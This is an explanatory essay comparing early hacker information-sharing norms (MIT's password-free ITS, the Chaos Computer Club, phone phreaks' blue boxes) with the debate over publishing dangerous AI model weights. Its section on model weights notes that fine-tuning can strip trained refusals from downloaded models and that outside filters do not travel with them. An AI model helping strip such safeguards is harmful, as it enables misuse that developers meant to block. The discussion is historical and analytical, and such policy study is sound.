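# Early hackers' sharing norms and the release of dangerous AI model weights

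## What is the hacker ethic, and why compare it with AI model weights?

The hacker ethic is a set of beliefs about computers and information that the American journalist Steven Levy ascribed to the first generations of computer enthusiasts. In *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, Levy (1984) traced these beliefs to a handful of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1959 and listed six tenets. The second, that all information should be free, is the best known. Since 2023, people have also invoked it in arguments about whether to publish advanced AI models. Some companies publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep theirs on their own servers, partly because they fear people will use them to attack computers or make biological weapons. Supporters of publication often answer that programmers have had this argument before,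 that openness won, and that much of the world's computing now runs on the resulting software.

A hacker, in the older sense used here, is a devoted and inventive programmer or explorer of technical systems. By 1984 many people also used the word for intruders who break into systems, which annoyed hackers in the older sense.

### Who the early hackers were

The word "hacker" took on its computing sense in MIT's Tech Model Railroad Club. Members who worked on the relays and telephone switches that ran the trains called a project a "hack" if its maker had shown style and done it partly for pleasure. In 1959 several of them began using the TX-0, one of the first transistor computers, which a military laboratory had passed on to MIT. Users of the university's big IBM machine had to hand punched cards to an operator and wait hours or days for a result, but at the TX-0 a student could run a program,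 watch it crash and fix it on the spot.

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the Unix operating system at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, belong to the same tradition, though Levy's story follows other people. According to *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026), AT&T had no idea what to do with Unix and licensed it to universities for $150 to $800. The laboratories that received it began modifying it, and programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the best-known modified version.

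In the mid-1970s, hobbyists around San Francisco started building their own small computers and showing them to one another at the Homebrew Computer Club. Some also explored the telephone network, the largest machine a curious teenager could reach. Levy's cast list includes John Draper, known as Captain Crunch, who hacked microprocessors and went to jail for exploring the phone system. It also includes Stewart Nelson, who connected an MIT computer to the phone lines to explore the system.

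### Levy's six tenets

In brief, the tenets are these:

1. Nobody should limit access to computers, or to anything else from which a person might learn how the world works.
2. All information should be free.
3. Mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
4. Judge hackers by their hacking, not by their degrees, age, race or position.
5. A computer can be a medium for art and beauty.
6. Computers can change your life for the better.

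Levy's case for the second tenet is mostly practical. A person who wants to fix or improve something needs to know how it works. The TX-0 arrived at MIT with almost no software, so its users wrote their own tools and kept them on punched paper tape in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take them. Nobody had to rewrite a program that someone else had already written, and anyone who saw how to improve a tool could change its code. For example, the hackers worked on shortening a routine that converted the machine's binary numbers to decimal. A clumsy programmer might need a hundred instructions for it. By combining the best parts of one another's versions, the hackers got it down to about fifty. They could not shorten it further until a programmer named Jenson found a different method that took forty-six instructions. He posted his program on a bulletin board for the others to study.

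The hackers also argued, more loosely, that any system would benefit from a free flow of information because a computer works only when bits flow freely among its parts. This analogy is weak. The practical argument is much better, but it covers only tools that a small circle of colleagues all needed and none had reason to fear. Levy calls the tenet a belief "sometimes taken unconditionally", which implies that not every hacker took it that way.

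Levy illustrates the first tenet with a more dangerous example. He writes that hackers hated driving because badly programmed traffic lights wasted their time, and that in a perfect hacker world anyone annoyed enough could open the control box at a junction and rework it. He does not consider what a botched repair would do to drivers. He does notice a smaller harm. When the railroad club ran short of parts, members took them at night from the places that stored them. People who were scrupulously honest in other matters did not think of this as stealing, which Levy calls "a willful blindness".

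In Levy's account, hackers at MIT agreed on the principles silently, and "no manifestos were issued". He told an audience of hackers in 1984 that people at MIT in the early 1960s did not raise a hand and vow to follow the hacker ethic, and that the term was his own, for "what I felt was a shared philosophy". The tenets are therefore a journalist's description, a quarter of a century later, of how some people had behaved. They are a poor guide to what hackers thought about dangerous information, and what hackers did when they had such information is better evidence.

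### The argument of November 1984

The book had brought that audience together. Stewart Brand, a writer and publisher who had reported on hackers as early as 1972, initiated a conference for all three of Levy's generations: the MIT and Stanford programmers, the builders of the first personal computers, and the younger people who wrote software for them. About 125 hackers came to Fort Cronkhite, on the coast north of San Francisco. Brand (1985) then published a lightly edited transcript of one morning's discussion on the future of the hacker ethic, in which Levy moderated and thirty-six people spoke.

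The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from that morning, though people usually quote only half of it. Steve Wozniak, the designer of the Apple computer, had been complaining about companies that develop a product, decide it will not sell, and then refuse to let the engineer who made it take it elsewhere, so that nobody ever gets it. "That's a hiding of information, and that is wrong," he said. Brand replied that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", since a single fact at the right moment can change a person's life. But he said that "information wants to be free" as well, because spreading it becomes cheaper all the time, and he described the two as "fighting against each other."

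Brand's full remark is an observation about prices. He did not say which side ought to win, and he was not discussing whether a release is safe. His point about falling costs is still relevant to danger, because information that is easy to copy is hard to recall, but Brand did not draw that conclusion. Wozniak's reply was also about economics. He said, "Information should be free but your time should not."

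Mark Miller, who worked on Xanadu, a plan for a worldwide system of writing and databases, objected to the book. He resented what he saw as Levy's attempt to make hackers as a group into opponents of intellectual property. Miller had considered himself a hacker since his schooldays and had always thought intellectual property was a good idea. Levy answered with the story of *Spacewar*, a computer game that Steve Russell wrote at MIT in 1961. Russell left the program in a drawer, other people took it out and improved it, and everyone got a better game. But Levy added that only about fifty of the computers that could run it were ever made, so Russell had no money to lose by sharing it.

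By 1984 there was plenty to lose, and the speakers had scattered across the possible positions:

- Brian Harvey, formerly of MIT, argued against owning software at all. He had written about nine-tenths of his version of the Logo programming language, he said, but on top of other people's structure, tools and hardware.
- Richard Greenblatt, whom Levy's book presents as the model MIT hacker, thought it fundamental that source code (the readable text of a program) be available, but was willing to combine that with royalties that shrank every year.
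- Robert Woodhead, co-author of the game *Wizardry*, gave away his programming tools and would let nobody touch the game.
- Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Macintosh's painting program, had found some graphics methods that he would have loved to explain to everyone. He kept quiet about them because he did not want IBM to copy them.

Atkinson is an early case of a hacker who deliberately withheld technical knowledge, and the room applauded. His motive was loyalty to Apple.

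The speakers hardly discussed danger, and none in the printed session asked whether some knowledge might be too harmful to publish. Two speakers did complain, one about theft and the other about military money. Harvey said he had felt very uncomfortable the night before, when a couple of people described making a living by stealing from the telephone company. Wozniak replied that he had used a blue box, a device for controlling the telephone network with tones, only to explore, and had paid for every call he would have made anyway. Henry Lieberman of the MIT AI Lab was disturbed that his employers had to ask the Defense Department for his salary and, as he put it, promise to build bombs in return. The session covers only one morning out of three days, so it is weak evidence of what hackers in general believed. Still, anyone who quotes "information wants to be free" in an argument about dangerous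 AI models is taking the phrase from a debate about who gets paid.

### What model weights are

The AI models in dispute are systems like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on a very large body of data, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers inside it. These numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. PBS describes them as the encoded knowledge that the model learned in training. The code that runs the model is separate from the weights. Anyone who has both, along with enough computing hardware, has a working copy of the model and can alter it.

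Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. They type into a website or app, or connect their own programs to the service, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call these models open-source, but the two terms differ. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, as the research institute Ai2 does with its OLMo models. Meta's Llama models and China's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight in his scheme.

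Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It costs far less than the original training and changes how the model behaves. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer records. Developers of closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning as a service, on their own terms. According to Lawfare, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models through a connection to its servers, but has restricted the material they may use. Someone who has downloaded Llama's weights can fine-tune them on anything.

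That freedom matters because it lets people avoid or remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. For example, Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, runs automated systems that screen users' questions for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down accounts. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that a downloaded model lacks these filters and that its developer cannot revoke access to it. A downloaded model does keep its trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them. This once took time and deep expertise, but according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it has recently become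 far easier and more popular.

### Who compares weights with what the hackers shared

Few people make the comparison in the hackers' own words. The security engineer Alec Muffett comes closest. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, copies leaked, and somebody in San Francisco posted a street flyer with a code for downloading them. Commenting on that leak, Muffett recalls "information wants to be free" as a saying from "the naive old days" and replaces it with a forecast that "learning and speech will be shared" whatever stands in the way. The forecast leaves open whether people ought to share them. DoraHacks' *The Hacker Paradigm* (2025) calls for a "new hacker paradigm" built on open-source projects, but its subject is how people will find purpose if AI takes over most work, and weights are at most a part of that.

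People appeal far more often to open-source software. In July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind the letter on the day it appeared. By 2 August, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235, including OpenAI, which had joined later. In November the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly also appealed to open source in an address to a conference of Python programmers. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, O'Reilly (2026) urged them to follow the example of the independent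 developers whose work let anyone "study a program, change it, and pass it on".

The pioneers of the 1980s did not call their work open source, a name that dates from about 1998. They called it free software, and their leader was Richard Stallman, a programmer at the MIT AI Lab who spoke at the 1984 conference and whom Levy's book calls "the last of the hackers". So the appeal to open source does lead back to MIT, through one man. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, had the office next to Stallman's and spent about two years arguing with him before changing sides. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, considers the fight over AI "the same — only bigger". (The letter's opening is strikingly close to a sentence that Siegel had published three weeks earlier.)

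The switch from hackers to open source makes the claim narrower and easier to defend. Someone can praise Linux, the free operating system that grew partly out of Stallman's project, without believing that all information should be free. They only need to believe that shared code has turned out well, and its record is impressive. *Free is good* (Secrets of OPM, 2026) puts the share of public cloud computing that runs on Linux as high as 90 percent, and credits the many outsiders who can find and fix flaws in open code.

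These arguments seem to reflect Levy's third tenet, on authority and decentralisation, more than his second. Siegel fears that a few firms will decide what everyone else may build. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander considers open weights the only way for users to truly own an AI. He also acknowledges that even if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone in the world can download it and train it to hack again.

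Critics dispute the comparison on several grounds. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that open-weight models benefit from open source's good reputation while offering few of its advantages, since outsiders can't inspect or improve them to the same degree. Kelkar doubts that the history of free software is a simple success. It was supposed to liberate computer users, but in his view it ended up liberating developers.

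Siegel concedes the most important safety objection, which is that released software provides a capability that a research paper only describes. He argues that this does not justify secrecy, because society does not respond to the risks of science by classifying physics. This is a poor example, as the US government has classified nuclear weapon designs since the 1940s. He is more convincing when he says that the relevant measure is the risk open models add beyond what is already available, which specialists call marginal risk.

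There is little disagreement left about harmless models. Some supporters of the July letter accused Anthropic, which Dario Amodei heads, of wanting a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies that the company ever sought one and writes that open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". The dispute is about dangerous models, for which neither a drawer of programming tools nor the success of Linux is an obvious precedent. Hackers did sometimes hold information that could hurt people. Did they share it anyway, and would their reasons for sharing or withholding it apply to model weights?

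## How did open sharing work at MIT, and what limits did later hackers add?

In the late 1960s the MIT hackers designed a shared computer system to their own taste, the Incompatible Time-sharing System (ITS), for a PDP-6 at the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It had no passwords, and any user could read, change or delete any other user's files. How they ran ITS is better evidence of their beliefs about access than Levy's list of tenets.

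### A computer without passwords

Time-sharing divides one computer among several people at separate terminals. The hackers opposed it at first because they had been using the PDP-6 one at a time, as if each of them owned it. According to Levy's *Hackers* (1984, reissued 2010), Bill Gosper, one of the lab's best programmers, talked of demolishing the machine if they had to share it. Ed Fredkin, who was helping to run the lab, won over Richard Greenblatt by promising that the hackers would control the new system. He also agreed to keep the computer free for a single user late at night.

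MIT's hackers had an example of what to avoid in the same building, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which required accounts and passwords. They learned to get around the passwords, and sometimes printed a list of all the current ones and left it under an administrator's door. When Greenblatt and Stewart Nelson wrote the core of the Incompatible Timesharing System (ITS) in a few weeks, they left passwords out. Tom Knight chose the name to show how different the system was from CTSS.

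Anyone could log in at an ITS terminal under any name. Regular users kept their files on a shared disk, where others were welcome to look through them. Someone who needed a routine for calculating sines could find Gosper's, which took only ten instructions. Users could also correct mistakes they noticed in other people's programs. One command listed everybody on the machine, and a user could then switch to a colleague's terminal, watch the code appear and add lines to it. Hackers also used this feature for jokes, such as sending a six-legged bug across a colleague's screen to eat a faulty program.

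The strangest feature of ITS was a command, KILL SYSTEM, that let anyone crash the computer. On other systems, young hackers proved themselves by finding ways to crash the machine, such as swamping it with endless calculations, and each new safeguard made the feat more impressive. Crashing ITS took no skill, so people rarely did it, apart from the occasional newcomer who wondered what the command was for. Levy goes too far when he concludes that "the best security was no security at all". The command removed showing off as a motive for crashing the system, but it would have made crashing it easy for anyone who wanted to stop other people's work.

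Richard Stallman, who joined the lab in 1971, explained the designers' reasons in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986* (Stallman, 1986). He described file protection mainly as a way for a self-appointed system manager to get power over everyone else, and the hackers did not want to give anybody that power. They also wanted whoever was there when something broke at night to be able to repair it, rather than have to go home and wait for an official who knew less about the problem.

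Stallman told the same audience about a man outside the lab who wrote to one of the people working on Macsyma, an algebra program, to ask for help. Somebody else answered a few hours later, and the man was horrified that a third person had read his letter. According to Stallman, the hackers' attitude was, "You got your answer sooner; why are you unhappy?" Stallman meant the story to show an ungrateful outsider, but the man had never agreed to the lab's customs and had assumed that a letter to one person was private.

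### What kept order, and how well

ITS users could have ruined one another's work at any time, but in Levy's account they did not. The group was small, and its members could see what everyone else was doing. If someone made a bad change to the system, everyone's programs crashed and people soon found out who was responsible. Members also needed one another's programs. Much of the damage was easy to undo by restarting the machine or fixing a broken routine, although a deleted file might be lost permanently.

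The lab was also selective. Marvin Minsky, who headed it, said that it encouraged people to try the system, but "if they were harmful or incompetent, they'd be encouraged to go away." Hackers called such people losers and could be cruel to them. Brian Harvey, who met the hackers' standard himself, told the 1984 hackers' conference that people at the AI Lab had to be stars to avoid abuse, and that he hated this. The openness of ITS therefore depended partly on who was around to use it.

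Outsiders could use the machine as guests, whom the lab called tourists. Users could watch each other's terminals, and this helped police the tourists. Stallman recalled that tourists loved to spy on people, so somebody was usually watching when one of them caused trouble. The troublemaker's friends would be angry, because they knew the lab would keep admitting guests only if guests behaved. Usually someone knew who he was and could get him to stop. If not, the hackers blocked all connections from the place he was using until he lost interest. They could do this because guests were using the lab's computer, but they could not have stopped a guest who had his own copy of the system.

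Bruce Baumgart thought the other speakers at the 1984 conference had forgotten the bad nights of open computing. He was probably describing Stanford, since Brand identifies him in the transcript as an early hacker at its AI laboratory. A person might be trying to finish a paper while somebody else was altering the text editor, or trying to capture a television picture while somebody's music filled the disk. "There was anarchy," he said, and people went home with nothing done because a more powerful user, who knew more codes, had trampled on their work. He asked the others whether they had always been the biggest dog on the machine. Stallman answered only for himself, saying that he had never tried to eat smaller dogs and that when people treated him as a superior, he told them to do what they thought right.

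There is similar testimony from MIT. Rheingold (1985) interviewed David Rodman, who came across the hackers in 1960, aged ten, and stayed until 1967. In his time they fought "wheel wars", interfering with one another's files and trying to crash the system. Everyone connected could lose hours or weeks of work in a crash, but the hackers excused it if it exposed a weakness that the system's programmers had missed. A milder prank, the cookie monster, filled the victim's code with the word COOKIE until the victim thought of typing it. Since Rodman left at about the time ITS began, much of this probably happened on earlier systems, and it may be the behaviour that KILL SYSTEM ended. Still, Levy relied heavily on Greenblatt, Gosper and Knight, who had more to gain and less to fear from an open machine than a beginner did.

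### Locks and passwords

In 1968 the hackers had a chance to spread ITS across the country, when representatives of about a dozen large institutions met at the University of Utah to choose a standard time-sharing system for the PDP-10, the successor to the PDP-6. Greenblatt and Knight argued for ITS, which was already running. The alternative, TENEX, from the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, had not yet been implemented. But ITS had no built-in security, and the two hackers were asking the institutions to commit millions of dollars of equipment to it. They failed to persuade them. Knight later blamed his own political naivety and suspected that the decision had been fixed before the meeting. Greenblatt insisted that they could have won if they had really wanted to, but he was more interested in improving the system at MIT. Neither explanation includes the obvious difficulty that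 a large institution could not count on its users knowing and watching one another as the hackers did.

At about the same time, the hackers found a use for locks, when the lab heard that a march against the Vietnam War would end on its floor. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for everything at the lab, including ITS, and opponents of the war suspected the lab of using its computers to help fight it. Harvey, who organised antiwar demonstrations himself, had told other activists that this was untrue, but they had not believed him.

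Russell Noftsker, the administrator, feared that someone would blow up the computer. He replaced the glass in the doors with steel plates and covered them with wood so that the place would look less like a fortress. He also installed half-inch bulletproof plastic beside the doors. For several days, only people on an approved list could officially enter. He gave staff about forty cameras to photograph the demonstrators, and some hackers rigged the lifts so that they would not go straight to the ninth floor. Noftsker estimated that twenty or thirty demonstrators came. They stayed outside for a while and then left.

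The list soon lapsed, but the locks stayed. This was odd, because the hackers had long enjoyed defeating locks. David Silver, a teenager the hackers had adopted, spent nights crawling above false ceilings to take locks apart, and once made a key to a room whose safe held the other keys. Some hackers had said they would not work in a place with locks, but they tolerated these because they kept out people they feared. This is an early case of hackers restricting access because of possible harm, though they were protecting a machine from attack, not withholding knowledge that someone might misuse.

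Stallman fought passwords for years. In the 1970s, MIT's separately run Laboratory for Computer Science began to require them on one of its machines. Levy describes how Stallman broke the encryption on the password file and sent users messages that quoted their own passwords back to them. He suggested that they switch to an empty password, which took only a press of the return key. By his count, a fifth of the users eventually did. When the laboratory put a stronger system on its other computer, he found that changing one word in the program would make it print each user's password on the main console, where anyone walking past could read it.

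He also withheld software. When he finished a new version of his popular text editor, EMACS, he refused to let the Laboratory for Computer Science use it because of the lab's security policy. He admitted that this punished users for a policy others had made, and that in a sense he was holding them hostage. Like Bill Atkinson, who kept quiet about his graphics methods, he held something back for reasons that had nothing to do with danger.

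The pressure for passwords came partly from outside MIT. The Defense Department threatened to disconnect the AI Lab's computer from the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, because anyone who walked into the lab could use it to reach other machines on the department's network. Stallman thought people should have this access, but it exposed the owners of those machines to risks that only the lab's hackers had accepted.

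Networks changed the guests as well. In the MIT AI Lab's *Tourist Policy and Rules for Tourist Use of ITS Machines*, an undated document, the staff explained why an old custom now needed written rules. A guest used to come in person, sponsored by a member who taught him how to program and how to behave. Home terminals and networks had brought in many more guests and made the contact impersonal. The new rules tried to restore some of the old supervision:

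- Each guest received a username, a password and an advisor from the staff, and could not lend the account to anyone.
- On weekdays guests were to stay off between nine in the morning and midnight unless their advisor had agreed.
- They were not to alter or delete system files or other people's files.
- They needed a member's permission to create or change a mailing list, since an innocent-looking mistake could cripple the mail system.

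The files still had no protection, so the rules relied on users being careful. The staff also tried to take the fun out of vandalism, as KILL SYSTEM had, by telling users that "It requires no great cleverness to find ways to crash the machine." Stallman recalled the older custom as much more generous. He said the hackers had hoped guests would start changing the system's programs, because it showed they wanted to contribute. Guests began with small tools, which members checked, and went on to larger ones, and a few ended up with jobs at the lab.

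By the early 1980s even Stallman saw that some newcomers were abusing the freedom. He blamed the systems they had learned on, where everyone assumed that people would constantly sabotage unprotected files. Then companies hired away nearly all the lab's good programmers. The remaining professors and students chose a commercial system, Twenex, for their next computer because they expected the manufacturer to maintain it. Twenex was descended from TENEX, which had competed with ITS in Utah.

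Twenex came with security turned on, and the lab could not simply turn it off. Stallman explained that its designers had assumed only a few trusted people would be able to give dangerous commands, so they had built no other protection against accidental damage. ITS had such protections because everyone could do everything on it. At first all the lab's staff had full powers on the new machine, but after about six months someone began removing those powers from most people. Stallman restored them twice, the second time by halting the computer and altering it so that it stopped checking passwords. He used his login name as his password and told everybody, so that strangers could log in as him, often two or three at once. The managers kept removing his account, and he eventually gave up.

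### Other people's records

The files on ITS belonged mostly to people who had chosen to use it, but by the 1980s computers also held the records of people who had never chosen to use those systems. Rheingold mentions that in 1983 teenage intruders almost crashed a hospital computer that tracked patients' medication. While a crash at MIT in the 1960s could at least teach the system's builders something, the hospital's patients would have gained nothing from one.

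German hackers worked hardest on this problem. Several of them belonged to the Chaos Computer Club, which went public in Hamburg in early 1984 and published a programme that February. *Das Chaos Computer Buch* (Wieckmann, 1988), a collection of essays by members and friends of the club, quotes its demand for a new human right to exchange information worldwide, without hindrance or control, among all people and "other intelligent beings". That spring, members obtained a postal official's password for Telebox, the post office's trial electronic mail service. When the post office noticed and blocked their access, Wau Holland, one of the club's leaders, phoned the official, pretended to be a technician and got a new password. The members then looked through customers' mailboxes for weeks. They called it a harmless joke, like ringing a doorbell and running away.

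Their most famous stunt came in November of the same year, the month of the hackers' conference in California. *Avantgarde der Computernutzung* (Erdogan, 2021), a history of early German computer hackers, recounts it. Holland and Steffen Wernéry said they got the login of a Hamburg savings bank through a flaw in Btx, the post office's new screen-text service. They wrote a program that used the login to call up one of the club's own pages all night, at 9.97 marks a time. After about 13,500 calls, the bank owed the club 134,694.70 marks. They did not want the money, and went to the press.

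The post office first admitted that a flaw had made this possible. It later insisted that a login and its password could never have appeared on the screen together, and some other hackers also doubted the story. Holland and Wernéry stood by their account, even in front of Hamburg's data protection commissioner. The dispute is awkward for champions of open information, since only those two knew what really happened. Erdogan thinks the legend mattered more than the facts. The legend created an ideal of the hacker who takes nothing and exposes a company's carelessness with other people's data. By the mid-1980s, many Germans saw the club's members as experts on data protection as well as burglars.

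Many Germans had resisted the census planned for 1983, partly because they remembered the Nazi census of 1939, which registered people's "racial" descent. Erdogan finds that the hackers paid surprisingly little attention to the census protests. But they now presented themselves as protectors of private data while demanding free information for everybody, and they needed a way to reconcile the two.

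Reinhard Schrutzki addressed this problem in an essay on the hacker ethic in Wieckmann's collection. He called personal data the Achilles heel of the free information society. If everyone could see everything at any time, he argued, people would live in a world of glass and could not trust one another. He preferred guidelines that people understood to laws imposed on them, and cited the KILL SYSTEM command as proof that this could work. But he muddles the command's history, placing it on the older TX-0 as a protest against new passwords, whereas Levy describes it as part of the design of ITS.

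Schrutzki then listed some principles, mostly Levy's, and added one he thought obvious, against leaving rubbish in other people's data. He also cheerfully recalled that he and his friends used to copy network logins from notes stuck to terminals at trade fairs. The logins' owners paid for the calls, and the friends regarded the money as a scholarship. He evidently drew the line at personal information and damage, but not at running up companies' phone bills.

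The club's own list is longer. The Chaos Computer Club's *Hacker Ethics* contains Levy's six tenets, almost unchanged, and two additions from the 1980s:

- "Don't litter other people's data."
- "Make public data available, protect private data."

As background, the club cites the discovery that some people from the hacker scene had offered their skills to the KGB, the Soviet secret service. Members argued intensely about it and came to see intrusions into other people's systems as increasingly counterproductive. Constanze Kurz, a spokeswoman for the club, was still calling the affair "an absolute transgression" in DW's *Germany's Nice Hackers* (2008). But the affair became public only in March 1989, and Schrutzki had published the rule about littering the year before, so the scandal cannot be the whole explanation. The club explains the rule about private data separately, saying it wanted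 to protect individuals' privacy and strengthen access to information that concerns the public.

The second rule sensibly limits the belief that all information should be free, though it leaves much open to argument, such as whether a politician's bank account is private. It also covers only the harm of exposing personal data. It can't be used to decide whether to publish a description of how to break into a thousand computers, because that description contains nobody's personal data.

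American hackers set similar limits. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang that programmers at Stanford began in 1975, came to define the hacker ethic in two ways. The first is the belief that sharing information is a powerful good and that hackers have a duty to share their expertise. The second is the belief that breaking into systems for fun and exploration is acceptable as long as the intruder commits no theft, vandalism or breach of confidentiality. Even reading a stranger's private file breaches confidentiality. The Jargon File notes that hackers accepted the first belief much more widely than the second.

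John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher who wrote songs for the Grateful Dead, had his confidential credit record exposed during an online debate. *Harper's Magazine* held the debate among hackers, intruders and their critics in December 1989 and published it the following March. Barlow sympathised with explorers but had mocked two young intruders from New York. One of them, who called himself Phiber Optik, responded by posting the record, which he had taken from the computers of the credit agency TRW. In his essay *Crime and Puzzlement* (1990), Barlow wrote that nobody had ever frightened him so much. He took the posting as a hint that the intruders could alter his record as well as read it.

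Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had analysed the Internet worm of 1988, turned this kind of fear into a general argument. In *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (1992), he reasoned that if all information is free, anyone may look at anything and nobody can have any privacy. If information also belongs to no one, anyone may change it, and people could no longer trust bank balances or medical records. Controlling who may alter a record solves the second problem, but it means giving up the principle that all information is free.

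The objection is sound if the slogan is taken literally. Stallman, who had come closer than almost anyone to living by it, had already stated a narrower belief. Dorothy Denning, a computer security researcher, quoted him in a 1990 paper on intruders as saying that all "generally useful" information should be free, by which he meant that people should be free to copy and adapt it, whatever its price. Denning explained that he did not include confidential information about individuals or credit card numbers. With that exception, a hacker could defend both shared programs and Barlow's privacy. Neither Stallman's exception nor the Chaos Computer Club's rule settled whether it was right to publish technical knowledge that was useful to both honest people and criminals.

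## What happened when published knowledge exposed the telephone network?

In the early 1970s, American telephone enthusiasts who called themselves phone phreaks published instructions that readers could use to explore the long-distance network or steal calls. The instructions exploited a real flaw, which AT&T, the network's owner, took about twenty years to remove from much of the country. In 1990, telephone companies and federal prosecutors said that another publication had endangered emergency calls, but their claim was discredited after four days in court.

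### How a tone could seize a line

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, began replacing long-distance operators with automatic switching machines in the 1950s. The machines signalled to one another which lines were free and where to send each call. They used audible tones, which travelled along the same lines as people's voices, so anyone who could make the right sounds into a telephone could control the machines.

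Rosenbaum (1971), in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, an article for Esquire magazine, introduced the public to the people who did this. The longer version that The Stacks Reader has republished explains the method, which worked roughly like this:

1. An idle long-distance line carried a steady tone of 2,600 cycles per second, which stopped when a call took over the line.
2. The phreak dialled a toll-free number in a distant city and, while it was ringing, played the same tone into the phone. The distant machine reacted as if the caller had hung up.
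3. The phreak stopped the tone. The distant machine treated this as the start of a new call and waited for a number.
4. The phreak played the number he really wanted as a series of beeps, each made of two tones, and the machine connected him.

The billing equipment at the phreak's end had recorded only a call to a toll-free number, so he paid nothing. A blue box had twelve or thirteen buttons for making these tones. Gum and Oxford explained in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, published in Bell's magazine in 1978, that it got its name because the first one Bell found, in 1961, was blue. A black box did a simpler job at the other end of the line. It hid the signal that someone had answered from the exchange, so Bell never charged the caller.

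Phreaks could eavesdrop as well as make free calls. Rosenbaum describes how they reached the lines that operators used to check whether a number was busy, and could then listen to strangers' conversations. In *Exploding the Phone*, a history of the phreaks, the engineer Phil Lapsley writes that one of them showed an FBI informant how to eavesdrop on the FBI.

### Who published what

Bell itself published the most important information. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) describes a Bell advertisement in *Popular Mechanics* that compared automatic dialling to playing a tune on a musical keyboard. Bell also released an educational film with recordings of the actual tones, and its research journal printed something close to a step-by-step guide to starting and ending long-distance calls. As a monopoly, AT&T did not fear that competitors would use its secrets, and it seems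 to have given little thought to what its customers might do with them.

A blue-box maker whom Rosenbaum called Al Gilbertson had played with telephones for several years before he came across the journal article in an engineering library. He then built a working box in about twelve hours. He told Rosenbaum that Bell had since withdrawn that issue from libraries, but that it was "too late" and the information was "all public now."

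Criminals were using blue boxes well before Esquire wrote about them in October 1971. Bell's tests of fraud-detection equipment in the 1960s led to successful prosecutions of major offenders, many of whom, Gum and Oxford write, had links to organised crime. Gilbertson had been selling boxes for $1,500 each when a man he described as a front for a Las Vegas crime syndicate ordered a thousand at $300 each. Bookmakers wanted them so they could place bets across the country without paying for hours of calls. The article therefore taught these people little, and it mostly reached curious amateurs.

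In Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Ron Rosenbaum and “The Secrets of the Little Blue Box”*, Rosenbaum recalls leaving most of the tone combinations out of his Esquire article, perhaps at the request of the magazine's lawyers, so that nobody could build a blue box from the article alone. He printed the combinations for three digits. Steve Wozniak read the article and showed it to his friend Steve Jobs. They found the missing combinations in an engineering journal, probably in a library at Stanford, and built a box of their own. The omission may have stopped less determined readers, though nobody counted how many.

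The Yippies, theatrical radicals who opposed the Vietnam War, had no such hesitation. Their best-known leader, Abbie Hoffman, wanted the blue box for what he called the revolution's arsenal. In 1971 he and Alan Fierstein, an engineering student who wrote as Al Bell, founded a newsletter, the *Youth International Party Line*. Bruggeman counts hundreds of diagrams, guides and parts lists in it. The newsletter also explained how to use other people's telephone credit card codes, which shifted the cost from the company to the cardholder.

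The editors gave political reasons for this. AT&T was a huge monopoly that worked closely with the Pentagon, and the government had taxed telephone calls to help pay for the war. The editors thought information about the network belonged to the public and that spreading it was a service. But when a reader suggested gluing up the coin slots of pay telephones, they objected that indiscriminate damage could hurt an ordinary person who needed to make an emergency call.

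Other readers objected to how the editors portrayed the enemy. A phreak in Denver named Nancy wrote in 1973 that Bell's employees were poor and exploited too. That year Hoffman stepped back, and the newsletter became *TAP*. The new editors said they advocated nothing and would simply print technical information that was unavailable or unclear elsewhere. *TAP* later filled with libertarian politics and articles about guns, and it closed in 1984.

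### The magazine that Bell recalled

Bell did stop one publication, at least for a time. In June 1972, *Ramparts*, a radical magazine in California, printed four pages on how to build a black box. According to Ramparts' *How the Phone Company Interrupted Our Service* (1972), a telephone company agent then visited the magazine's San Francisco distributor and left copies of a section of the state's penal code that made selling "plans or instructions" for a device to avoid telephone charges punishable by up to a year in jail. The agent made no explicit threat, but the issue never went on sale in the city.

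AT&T already knew what was in the issue because the magazine's own printer had sent it an advance copy. The company's lawyers then indicated that more than 500 wholesalers and thousands of shops could face charges as well. They also made several demands of the editors:

- the copyright to the article, so that Bell could take action against anyone who reprinted it
- the printing plates
- a promise never to publish anything similar
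- the list of subscribers, who had already received their copies, so that Bell could watch them.

The editors refused to identify their readers but agreed to recall the issue to protect the people who sold it. No court had ordered the recall or considered whether the article was dangerous.

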